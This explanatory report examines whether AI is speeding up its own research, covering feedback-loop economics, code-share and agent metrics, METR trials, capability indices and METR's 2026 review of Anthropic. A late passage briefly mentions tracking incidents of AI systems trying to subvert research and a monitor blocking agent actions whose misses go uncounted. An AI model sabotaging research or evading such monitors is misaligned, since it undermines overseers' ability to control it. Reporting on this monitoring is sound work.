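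They are most confident that diminishing returns would not prevent an explosion. They consider the evidence on computing power mixed. Data could also run short, because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. Models can generate their own training data in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the results, but fields such as biology may depend on slow real-world experiments. They found no direct evidence on how much long training runs would delay the process.

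These obstacles compound each other, so considering them one at a time makes the case for self-sustaining progress look stronger than it is. An r of 1.9 is high enough to overcome diminishing returns, but not if a shortage of computing power cuts it to a third. The estimates also share much of their evidence. Davidson and Houlden started from Epoch's computer vision result, which Eth and Davidson had also relied on, and Chan's timing calculation uses Ho and Whitfill's figures. The agreement of several papers on values near or above 1 is therefore weaker support than it would be if the studies were independent.

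Chan and colleagues list further reasons why estimates of r could be too high or too low. Growing computing power may have inflated past estimates. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, and a few brilliant AI researchers might achieve what any number of mediocre ones could not. Economists have tested the equation mainly on inputs that grew by a few percent a year, whereas an explosion could multiply the research workforce a hundredfold within months or years.

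They recommend that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers. With those figures, economists could estimate r without using publications as a proxy for effort, and Whitfill and Wu could replace their assumption about research computing with data.

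## What AI companies and evaluators measure about AI doing AI research

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish data about their own use of AI in research, while outside groups continued to measure what the models can do. The feedback loop requires AI to do research work, that work to speed up research as a whole, and the faster research to produce AI that speeds up the next round. Most of the published figures concern only the first step.

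### Code and agent activity

The most quoted figure is the share of code that AI writes. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that this share rose at Anthropic from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In a securities filing that Infobae covered in October 2026, the company put Claude's share of its September code at over 90%.

This figure measures how much of the code AI wrote, not how much time the researchers saved. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in a post that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90% of the code, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of code of very little value.

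The volume of code is somewhat more informative. Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies a labour uplift above 2 from coding agents alone. Such an estimate depends partly on how much each line of code is worth. Suppose coding accounts for a third of the value of research work, and its elasticity of substitution with the rest is 1. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by the cube root of 8, which is 2. If each line is worth half as much as before, the multiplier falls to 1.6.

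The October filing put daily code per engineer at over 45 times the 2024 level, which by the same formula would multiply output by 3.6. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gave a much lower estimate, describing the company's research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Either much of the extra code adds little, or other work is holding research back. That work could be code review, since The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes human reviewers as the company's new bottleneck.

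OpenAI publishes a different measure of activity. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by October this had reached $2,400. But eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the company has not shown a matching increase in scientific output. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's supply of computing power had also grown, so agents may not be the main cause.

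### Research led by AI

Anthropic also has an index that covers research tasks beyond coding. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development by the AL4 standard in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, but none of the work had reached AL5.

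IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured Claude's role in its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories in its most detailed tier. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

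Claude is rating its own contribution, so the ratings may be biased. A constant bias would inflate every reading without producing the rise, but newer models might also grade more generously, which could explain some of it. The size of the rise also depends on the cut-off for AL4. More than 90% of the work was already at the level of collaboration or above in August, so a modest improvement in the models could move many tasks up to AL4 at once.

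The 26% share is also a poor measure of speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would go ten times as fast. The share can therefore rise for a long time with little effect on the pace of research before the effect becomes large, as long as the remaining human tasks don't grow.

### Research tasks completed unaided

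An agent's success rate is a closer measure of useful output than the share of work it does. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, looks at tasks that researchers give to agents. It estimates that agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates vary widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model for its users).

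Projects usually need several such tasks in a row. If a project has five and each succeeds independently 46% of the time, agents will finish the whole project unaided about 2% of the time. In March, when the success rate on single tasks was half as high, the figure would have been 0.06%. Doubling the single-task rate makes finishing the project 32 times as likely, so whole projects could become automated quite suddenly.

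Because researchers choose which tasks to delegate, the success rate can understate progress if they hand over harder work as agents improve, or overstate it if they learn to avoid what agents do badly. OpenAI's September analysis used an AI classifier to judge success and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

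Very little of what OpenAI's agents wrote was high-level planning, so people were still deciding what to work on. Anthropic has tested this kind of judgement by asking whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. However, the researchers may have chosen unusually badly at these points, which would make the comparison easier for Claude.

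### METR's trials of developers

Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps them. The best evidence on whether such answers can be trusted comes from a randomised trial that Joel Becker and colleagues at METR ran in early 2025. They had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 real tasks in software projects the developers knew well, and randomly chose which tasks could be done with AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they actually took 19% longer with AI.

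METR followed up on the study that found a slowdown, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that more recent models speed developers up materially. The raw data probably understate the effect, because some developers refused to take part or held back tasks that they expected AI to accelerate. Many developers also now run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer shows how productive they are. METR considers the method unreliable for these reasons. The early result is out of date as a measure of AI's effect on productivity, but it is still a good reason to distrust self-reports.

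Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026, reportedly made the company's employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts this, and also disputes how labour uplift translates into overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take an uplift of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it observed. Redwood guesses that a fivefold uplift would be enough. Because these estimates differ so much, even a perfect measurement of uplift wouldn't settle how fast AI is improving.

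### METR's time horizon

METR bases an AI's time horizon on its performance on a set of tasks, mostly in software, rather than on company records or anyone's impressions. It pays skilled people to do the tasks and times them. It then runs the AI on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the AI's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%. One task, which takes programmers about eight hours, is to speed up a tool for testing trading strategies by writing special code for graphics chips.

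| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 (2025) | about 3 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | at least 16 hours |

The GPT figures come from the newsletter Understanding AI, and the Mythos figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The Mythos figure is a lower bound because it is at the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. The time horizon used to double every seven months, but recently it has doubled about every four months.

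A 50% success rate is too low for much practical work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that the best model at the time had an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to 70 minutes. Code can also pass automatic tests without being good enough to use. METR examined bug fixes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, and found that the projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

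Even with these weaknesses, the trend is useful for rough forecasts. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028. The arithmetic is plausible. If the time horizon doubled every four months from 16 hours in spring 2026, it would reach about 1,400 hours by then, or eight months of full-time work. Longer horizons would show that AI could take over more research, but they wouldn't show whether research had sped up.

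### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single benchmark stops being informative once models score close to 100%. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, gets around this by combining dozens of benchmarks. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores together. Models don't need to have taken the same tests, as long as enough of the tests overlap. A 2024 model and a 2026 model can be compared through the models in between.

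Since only differences between C and D matter, Epoch can choose the units, and it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 154, with a confidence interval from 151.5 to 158.4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 came out 14 months apart, and at that rate of 20 points in 14 months, the width of the interval equals about five months of progress.

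The ECI has no doubling time, because a score of 300 wouldn't mean twice the capability of 150. The natural measure of progress is points per year. As with Elo ratings in chess, a given gain in points multiplies a model's odds of success by a fixed factor. If ten points triple the odds on some benchmark, a model that scores 50% will score 75% after gaining ten points and 90% after gaining twenty.

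Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizon began to rise 40% faster in October 2024. These accelerations are real, but AI doing AI research is a poor explanation for them, since AI was still writing only a few percent of Anthropic's code in January 2025. Epoch notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning. An acceleration in the index is therefore not enough to show that AI is speeding up its own development.

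The same problem affects a newer jump, in Mythos Preview's score on Anthropic's internal version of the index. The forum post *Over eight months of progress in two* warned that Anthropic may optimise its models more for its own benchmarks, which would raise its scores above Epoch's. It also suggested that Mythos was a larger model, in which case the jump might be temporary. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd likewise thought it was too early to tell, because one model is a single data point and its training might have used an unusual amount of computing power.

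### Algorithmic efficiency

More computing power can raise capability without any improvement in research. Algorithmic efficiency excludes this effect because it measures how much less computing power developers need to reach the same capability. Chan, Padarath and colleagues would expect large, sustained increases in efficiency if automated research were speeding up AI progress, which makes efficiency the most direct of the indicators so far.

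In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Anson Ho and colleagues compared models' capability scores with estimates of the computing power used to train them, and estimated that efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capability. He reported that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates were typically too high.

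If outsiders overestimate training compute, they underestimate how efficient the models are. They also underestimate the rate of improvement only if their error has grown, since an estimate that is always double the true figure still gives the correct growth rate. Kaplan's account also makes it less likely that compute alone explains the 2026 gains, though he doesn't attribute the algorithmic progress to AI researchers.

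Even an accurate estimate of sixfold a year is not enough to show acceleration. Measuring acceleration would require comparable estimates for successive periods and data on how many researchers and experiments produced each gain. Some of the gains may also depend on larger training runs, as Gundlach's experiments suggested.

### Discoveries and Naam's sceptical case

Another approach is to count what research produces. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR used public time series of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models had accelerated discovery. Counts of discoveries are harder to inflate than lines of code. But public series omit the discoveries AI companies keep secret, probably including many of those that matter most for the next model. They also mix AI's contribution with the effects of more people and more computing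 power. The series on algorithms is the most relevant to the feedback loop, because a new theorem or software vulnerability seldom makes AI research faster.

METR had dealt with part of this problem in April, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality in the least time. METR classified the contributions by whether they came from people or AI agents. This provides a small-scale version of the data needed to measure the loop itself, since every entry improves AI training and its origin can be traced.

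The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the available data point to a weak loop. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which means it now has 10% to 20% of the strength it needs. If each gain leads to a further gain 10% to 20% as large, and so on, the loop adds only 11% to 25% to the progress that would have happened anyway.

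Naam argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest and that heavy use of AI brings sharply diminishing returns. Keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. This is a strong reason not to treat 3.1 agent-workdays or 90% of code as proof of acceleration. OpenAI could use ever more AI and still progress at a steady rate if ideas were getting harder to find as quickly as its agents improved.

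Naam's argument is less convincing as a forecast. The loop may be weak in 2026 because people still do much of the work, and the difference between 26% and 90% automation shows how quickly this could change. Chan, Winter and colleagues agree that productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an explosion, but citing the model by Cunningham and colleagues, they think the gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. Naam expects very rapid progress, acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and wants better data. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, is agnostic and doubts the answer matters much in practice, because he expects AI to become superhuman in most respects either way.

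### What remains unmeasured

In March 2026, Chan, Padarath and colleagues proposed 14 metrics for AI research automation. They argued that existing benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and leave out tasks such as choosing research ideas. They also called for experiments that compare people, AI systems and mixed teams on the same research tasks. If AI alone did better than a mixed team, that would suggest people had little left to add.

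Several of the other metrics would help to measure the feedback loop:

- how researchers divide their time, recorded by software instead of from memory
- how many researchers a company employs, and how widely their performance varies
- how it divides computing power between experiments, training and running its own agents
- what share of research spending goes to computing power instead of staff

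The last two would show whether AI was replacing labour, and they overlap with the data that economists need to estimate r. Each can mislead if read alone, because the computing share of spending also rises when chips become scarce and expensive, and headcount can grow during automation if the company is expanding.

Companies have since filled some of the gaps. Anthropic published how it allocated computing power during one week in July, and OpenAI's November report covers researchers' time, agent use relative to labour costs and its own ECI scores. But one week of data can't show a trend, and the two companies' figures aren't comparable because Anthropic rates kinds of work by how much of the work AI does, while OpenAI counts successes on tasks that researchers chose to delegate.

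Less is known about whether people can still check the work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest tracking how often AI-generated code and analyses turn out to have defects, and how much human review each had received. They also suggest recording incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert research, and how far companies rely on AI for high-stakes decisions. Anthropic has reported that its real-time monitor blocked about one in every 47,000 agent actions in August. The rate could be low because the agents rarely attempted harmful actions or because the monitor missed many of them, and nobody can tell which without knowing how many it missed.

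Some of these numbers would reveal trade secrets, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry totals. Confidentiality also limits what outside evaluators with inside access can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers speed up their own AI research.

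## A 2026 calibration of the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration

None of the company figures on code or agents shows whether AI's help is strong enough to keep research accelerating without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists, estimated how strong it would have to be in a paper released in July 2026 and revised in September. They measured AI ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By their estimate, each added point must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%, but the actual gain since coding agents appeared has been about 9% per point. Over ten points, gains of 15% would multiply productivity by about 4.0, and gains of 9% by about 2.4.

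### Two loops

In the model, gains in algorithmic efficiency affect the search for further gains in two ways. The direct effect can help or hinder, because a past discovery may give researchers something to build on or may have used up an easy idea. Better algorithms also yield more capable AI models from the same chips, and those models help researchers find the next improvement. Cunningham and colleagues call this second path the core feedback loop.

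The strength of each link is an elasticity. The strength of a path is the product of its elasticities, and the total is the sum over separate paths. Suppose that 1% better algorithms raise capability by 2%, and that 1% more capability raises research output by 0.2%. The core loop then has a strength of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. If the direct effect is 0.3, the total is 0.7.

Progress accelerates by itself if

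direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

The threshold is 1 because acceleration here means a rising percentage growth rate. When efficiency is 1% higher, research has to produce 1% more improvement to keep that rate the same. At 0.7, growth slows unless the company adds staff or chips. If models became twice as useful to research, the total would rise to 1.1 and growth would speed up even without these additions.

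### How shortages weaken a link

These elasticities can fall as AI improves. If agents can run experiments but have poor judgement about which ones are worth running, people still have to choose, and better agents just wait for them. This weakens the link from capability to research, as does too little compute for experiments or for running the agents. A lack of good data or training compute weakens the link from algorithms to capability.

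AI may also help with only part of the work, which could produce what the paper calls a growth spurt. If training a model involves two processes that cost 50 units each, and AI can improve only one of them, making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total from 100 to 55. Making it ten times cheaper again cuts the total only to 50.5. Some improvements also have low limits. For example, code that already achieves half of a chip's maximum performance can become at most twice as fast.

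Money could strengthen the feedback, because more capable models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues consider this loop slower and leave it out of their calibration, though they say it is already operating inside AI companies. A company could therefore fail the 15% test and still accelerate by spending more. Local opposition can interrupt this loop too, and it contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

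### Where the 15% comes from

To apply the condition to data, the economists combine staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers into a single quantity, research effort. They then rearrange the condition as a product of three factors:

return to research × gain in research effort per ECI point × ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

The return to research is the ratio r used in estimates of software progress. They set it to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seemed to triple each year. The efficiency figure comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the main training run on text. The effort figure is based on estimates that the number of staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. They had no data on the compute used to run AI researchers and assumed its share of spending was still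 small.

For the last factor, they compared models' ECI scores with the compute used to train them. Scores rose by about 4.5 points each time compute doubled, or 6.5 points each time it grew 2.72-fold (one natural-log unit). They assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

They had almost no evidence for the middle factor, so they calculated the value it would need. With the other two factors at 1 and 6.5, it has to exceed 1/6.5, or 0.154, which they round to 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

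### Where the 9% comes from

The estimate of actual gains starts in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent, Claude Code. Evidence at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster, so the calculation assumes no uplift at the start. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey reported with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated a fourfold uplift. A gain of 9% per point, compounded over 16 points, gives a factor of four.

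Multiplying the three factors gives a loop strength of about 0.56. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, research effort therefore rises by about 48%, short of the 100% that the condition requires. The rounded figures slightly understate the gap. A threshold of 0.154 on the logarithmic scale compounds to 16.6% per point, or a factor of 4.7 over ten points.

Even the 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. METR (2026) judged that the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Technical workers in a wider survey by METR (2026) reported an uplift of between 1.4-fold and twofold, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point. Others at METR dispute Kwa's estimate that Anthropic's uplift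 is above twofold.

The fourfold figure also measures only labour, which is one part of research effort. If labour accounts for a third of that effort and its elasticity of substitution with the other inputs is 1, a fourfold labour uplift raises total effort by only about 59%, or 3% per point.

The gain from the latest models may still be much higher than the average. If total uplift reached only 1.3-fold over the first eight points and then rose to fourfold over the last eight, each recent point would have added about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been increasing, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

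Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that Anthropic staff informally estimate their uplift from internal models at about 12-fold. Over 16 points, that would just reach the threshold. But the internal models probably score higher than Opus 4.8, which would spread the gain over more points. Cotra also assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally, so 12 times the labour would raise research effort only about 3.5-fold, and the loop would have roughly half the required strength.

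### How the answer changes with the inputs

The table changes one input at a time. The last column is the product of the three factors, which must exceed 1.

| Change | Required gain per ECI point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 0.56 |
| Algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year | 18% | 0.47 |
| Algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year | 13% | 0.64 |
| Algorithms improve 10-fold a year | 7% | 1.18 |
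| Research effort grows 4.3-fold a year | 20% | 0.43 |
| Algorithms add half as many ECI points | 31% | 0.28 |
| Labour uplift is twofold, not fourfold | 15% | 0.28 |
| Labour is a third of research effort | 15% | 0.19 |

The rates of algorithmic progress are all published estimates. The 2.5-fold figure covers pretraining at the scale of the largest models, while 3.5-fold and 10-fold are competing estimates that also include later stages of training. With the 10-fold estimate, the same 9% is enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

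That result combines a newer estimate of progress with an older estimate of research effort, and effort may have grown much faster since then. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If running AI researchers made up 10% of research spending and grew 100-fold in a year while everything else tripled, total effort would grow 4.3-fold. If algorithms also improved tenfold, the strength of the loop would be about 0.9, just below the threshold.

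The assumption that better algorithms work like more compute is also important, because some algorithms help only in large training runs. In an extreme case the economists consider, capability is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency beyond the level of compute adds nothing. With compute fixed at 100, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, and raising it further has no effect. The economists also suggest a reason for optimism about progress with fixed compute. Researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because they expected larger runs, and they might look for different methods if compute stopped growing.

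In a research note for METR (2026), two of the economists, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They think there are arguments that an acceleration would fizzle out, but none they find overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid one. The calculation is more useful for showing which measurements matter than for deciding whether AI companies have crossed the threshold.

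### Narrow and broad capability

The feedback loop can run even if AI improves only at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate narrow capability, which helps to find better algorithms, from broad capability, which raises output in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability appears in the condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate. Broad capability will accelerate too only if better algorithms keep improving it fast enough. They might not if, for example, a task requires data that companies can't easily collect.

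They expect a narrow acceleration to be more likely in the near term, especially in programming, mathematics and other areas where answers are easy to check. The latest models fit this pattern. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of them had the highest scores on the ECI. This is evidence of a gap at only one moment, so broad capability could still be rising quickly.

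Narrow progress might also produce broad progress. An AI system working to improve a benchmark score could discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, which would help in fields where data are scarce. But agents may keep finding small optimisations without finding the breakthroughs that would let models learn well in unfamiliar settings.

Agents can run out of easy gains even in optimisation work. METR compared the returns from spending on agents and on people in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Agents found improvements more cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agent result came from a single run, so it is only weak evidence about how later models would do. If the pattern held more generally, paying for more agent time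 would add little to the feedback, although smarter agents could still strengthen it.

### What companies could publish

Cunningham and colleagues list data that AI companies could collect and, in most cases, share. Each item would help determine a particular part of the calculation.

| Data requested | What it would help to determine |
|---|---|
| Training compute for models released after 2024 | Growth in algorithmic efficiency |
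| Staff numbers by seniority and by role | Growth in human research effort |
| Spending on experiments, by field and over time | Growth in research effort, and whether experiments limit it |
| Spending on running AI researchers | Growth in research effort, and AI's contribution to it |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | A separate check on growth in research effort |
| Results when teams receive random amounts of labour and compute | How well labour can replace experiments |
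| Trials of how much a more capable model helps researchers | Research gain per ECI point |
| AI's performance on real model-training problems, and its share of technical advances | Research gain per ECI point |
| Algorithmic efficiency at several scales of training | ECI points per unit of algorithmic progress |
| Capability and compute for recent models across a wide range of sizes | Whether the 6.5 figure stays constant |

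Because random allocation is expensive, the paper suggests surveying managers instead. Managers would estimate how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Spending on running AI researchers allows a second estimate of the missing factor. If a company spends its money efficiently, an input's share of research spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1%. Older estimates imply that one ECI point has the same effect as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Multiplying this by AI's share of research spending gives the gain in research effort per point. At a share of 10%, the gain is 1.5% to 3%, and the loop has 10% to 20% of the strength needed to sustain itself, the same range Naam found. Even at the 30% estimate, a company would have to spend more than half its research budget on running AI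 to pass the 15% threshold, and at the 15% estimate no share would be enough.

Companies have also begun to publish data that can help measure algorithmic progress. OpenAI released its pretraining loss over time, and Kaplan later released Anthropic's. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. Combining it with the compute used for each model would give a rate of algorithmic progress, but that rate would miss improvements in reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 700-fold fall between 2019 and 2026 in the compute needed to match GPT-2's loss. That is about 2.5-fold a year, near the low end of the estimates in the sensitivity table.

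### Measurements that would revise the 9%

The best replacement for the 9% would be an estimate from a trial that gives researchers models of different ability and compares how much the researchers achieve with each. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that trials comparing work with and without AI have become unreliable because more developers now refuse to work without it.

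METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem. Participants had eight hours of active working time to reduce the running time of a script that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

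Spreading this gain over the difference in the two models' ECI scores would give the gain per point. If the models were seven points apart, a 1.8-fold gain would be about 9% per point. If they were less than four points apart, the gain per point would exceed the 15% threshold. But the pilot covered only one optimisation task with an easily measured result, and measured the speed of human work. A convincing revision would need to cover many kinds of research task, including choosing what to study, and count the compute each group used for experiments.

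Repeating the trial with each new model would show whether the gain per point is rising. A single average over the period since February 2025 can't show this. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic instead measures how fast capability is improving, so it tests the effect of the whole loop.

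## METR's 2026 assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the extra speed. Five days later Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-driven acceleration. METR measured how quickly the models' abilities grew, so its study is more direct evidence about the feedback loop than code counts or staff surveys.

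### Access, payment and redactions

METR's study ran for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models and included forecasts of how a future model would score. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). It therefore had to rely largely on Anthropic's own test results for those models.

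The agreement also included a check on how Anthropic allocates its computing power. Anthropic removed this check from the scope partway through, according to *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a summary on a Korean programmers' forum.

METR had a formal agreement with Anthropic but says it took no payment for the work, Bot Mutiny reports. Anthropic did supply free tokens for its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis. This is METR's usual arrangement, and its website lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies that have given it access and tokens. Its other income is large by comparison, since METR's *Updates* page records about $71 million in funding commitments over six months in 2026. AP (2026) called METR an "independent monitoring group", which is fair financially, but METR depends on Anthropic much more for information and would need its cooperation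 to repeat the study.

Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR could also state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But Anthropic withheld from publication most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR conceded that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is desirable.

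Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, read METR as implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence, and wanted Congress to obtain the full report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, objected that the public had received METR's conclusion without the evidence for it. Mowshowitz may be right about the hidden evidence, but METR warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. Despite the redactions, readers can examine METR's chart of benchmark scores, but not its reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI.

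### How much faster the models improved

The public evidence comes mainly from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. METR's estimates of how much the pace changed vary with the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
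| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

These figures measure how much ability Anthropic's models gain in a year, not how often it releases them. On an index of this kind, equal gains in points correspond to equal multiples of training compute. If the AECI's scale is close to that of Epoch's public index, 15 points correspond to about a tenfold increase in training compute, and 29 points to about an 87-fold increase.

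METR's judgement covers only well-specified tasks, those with clear instructions and checkable answers. Epoch AI likewise cautioned that the acceleration it found in 2024 may have been smaller on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. Choosing a research direction is one such task, and it matters more to the feedback loop than most of what benchmarks measure.

The choice of October 2025 as the break also affects the answer. The jump in scores at Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 may partly reflect a larger model, as *Over eight months of progress in two* suggested. Mowshowitz notes that anyone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models' scores rule that out, but a jump followed by faster progress is still possible. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at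 Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well.

The chart may contain less independent evidence than it appears to. Two of the internal models have the same dates as public ones, and their scores differ by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the new pace. dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of one underlying model. The estimate has also grown as Anthropic finished more models. Mowshowitz recalls earlier estimates of at least 1.5 and about 1.7 in system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes with new models.

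METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, although such growth could have caused one without any help from AI in the research. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably influenced the initial change in late 2025.

In a comment on the METR study in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist proposes one such factor, that Anthropic may simply have begun large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI. Nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's scores showed no similar speedup until late 2025. If AI assistance had added a second acceleration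 on top of the first, the industry's best scores would have doubled their pace twice, and they have not.

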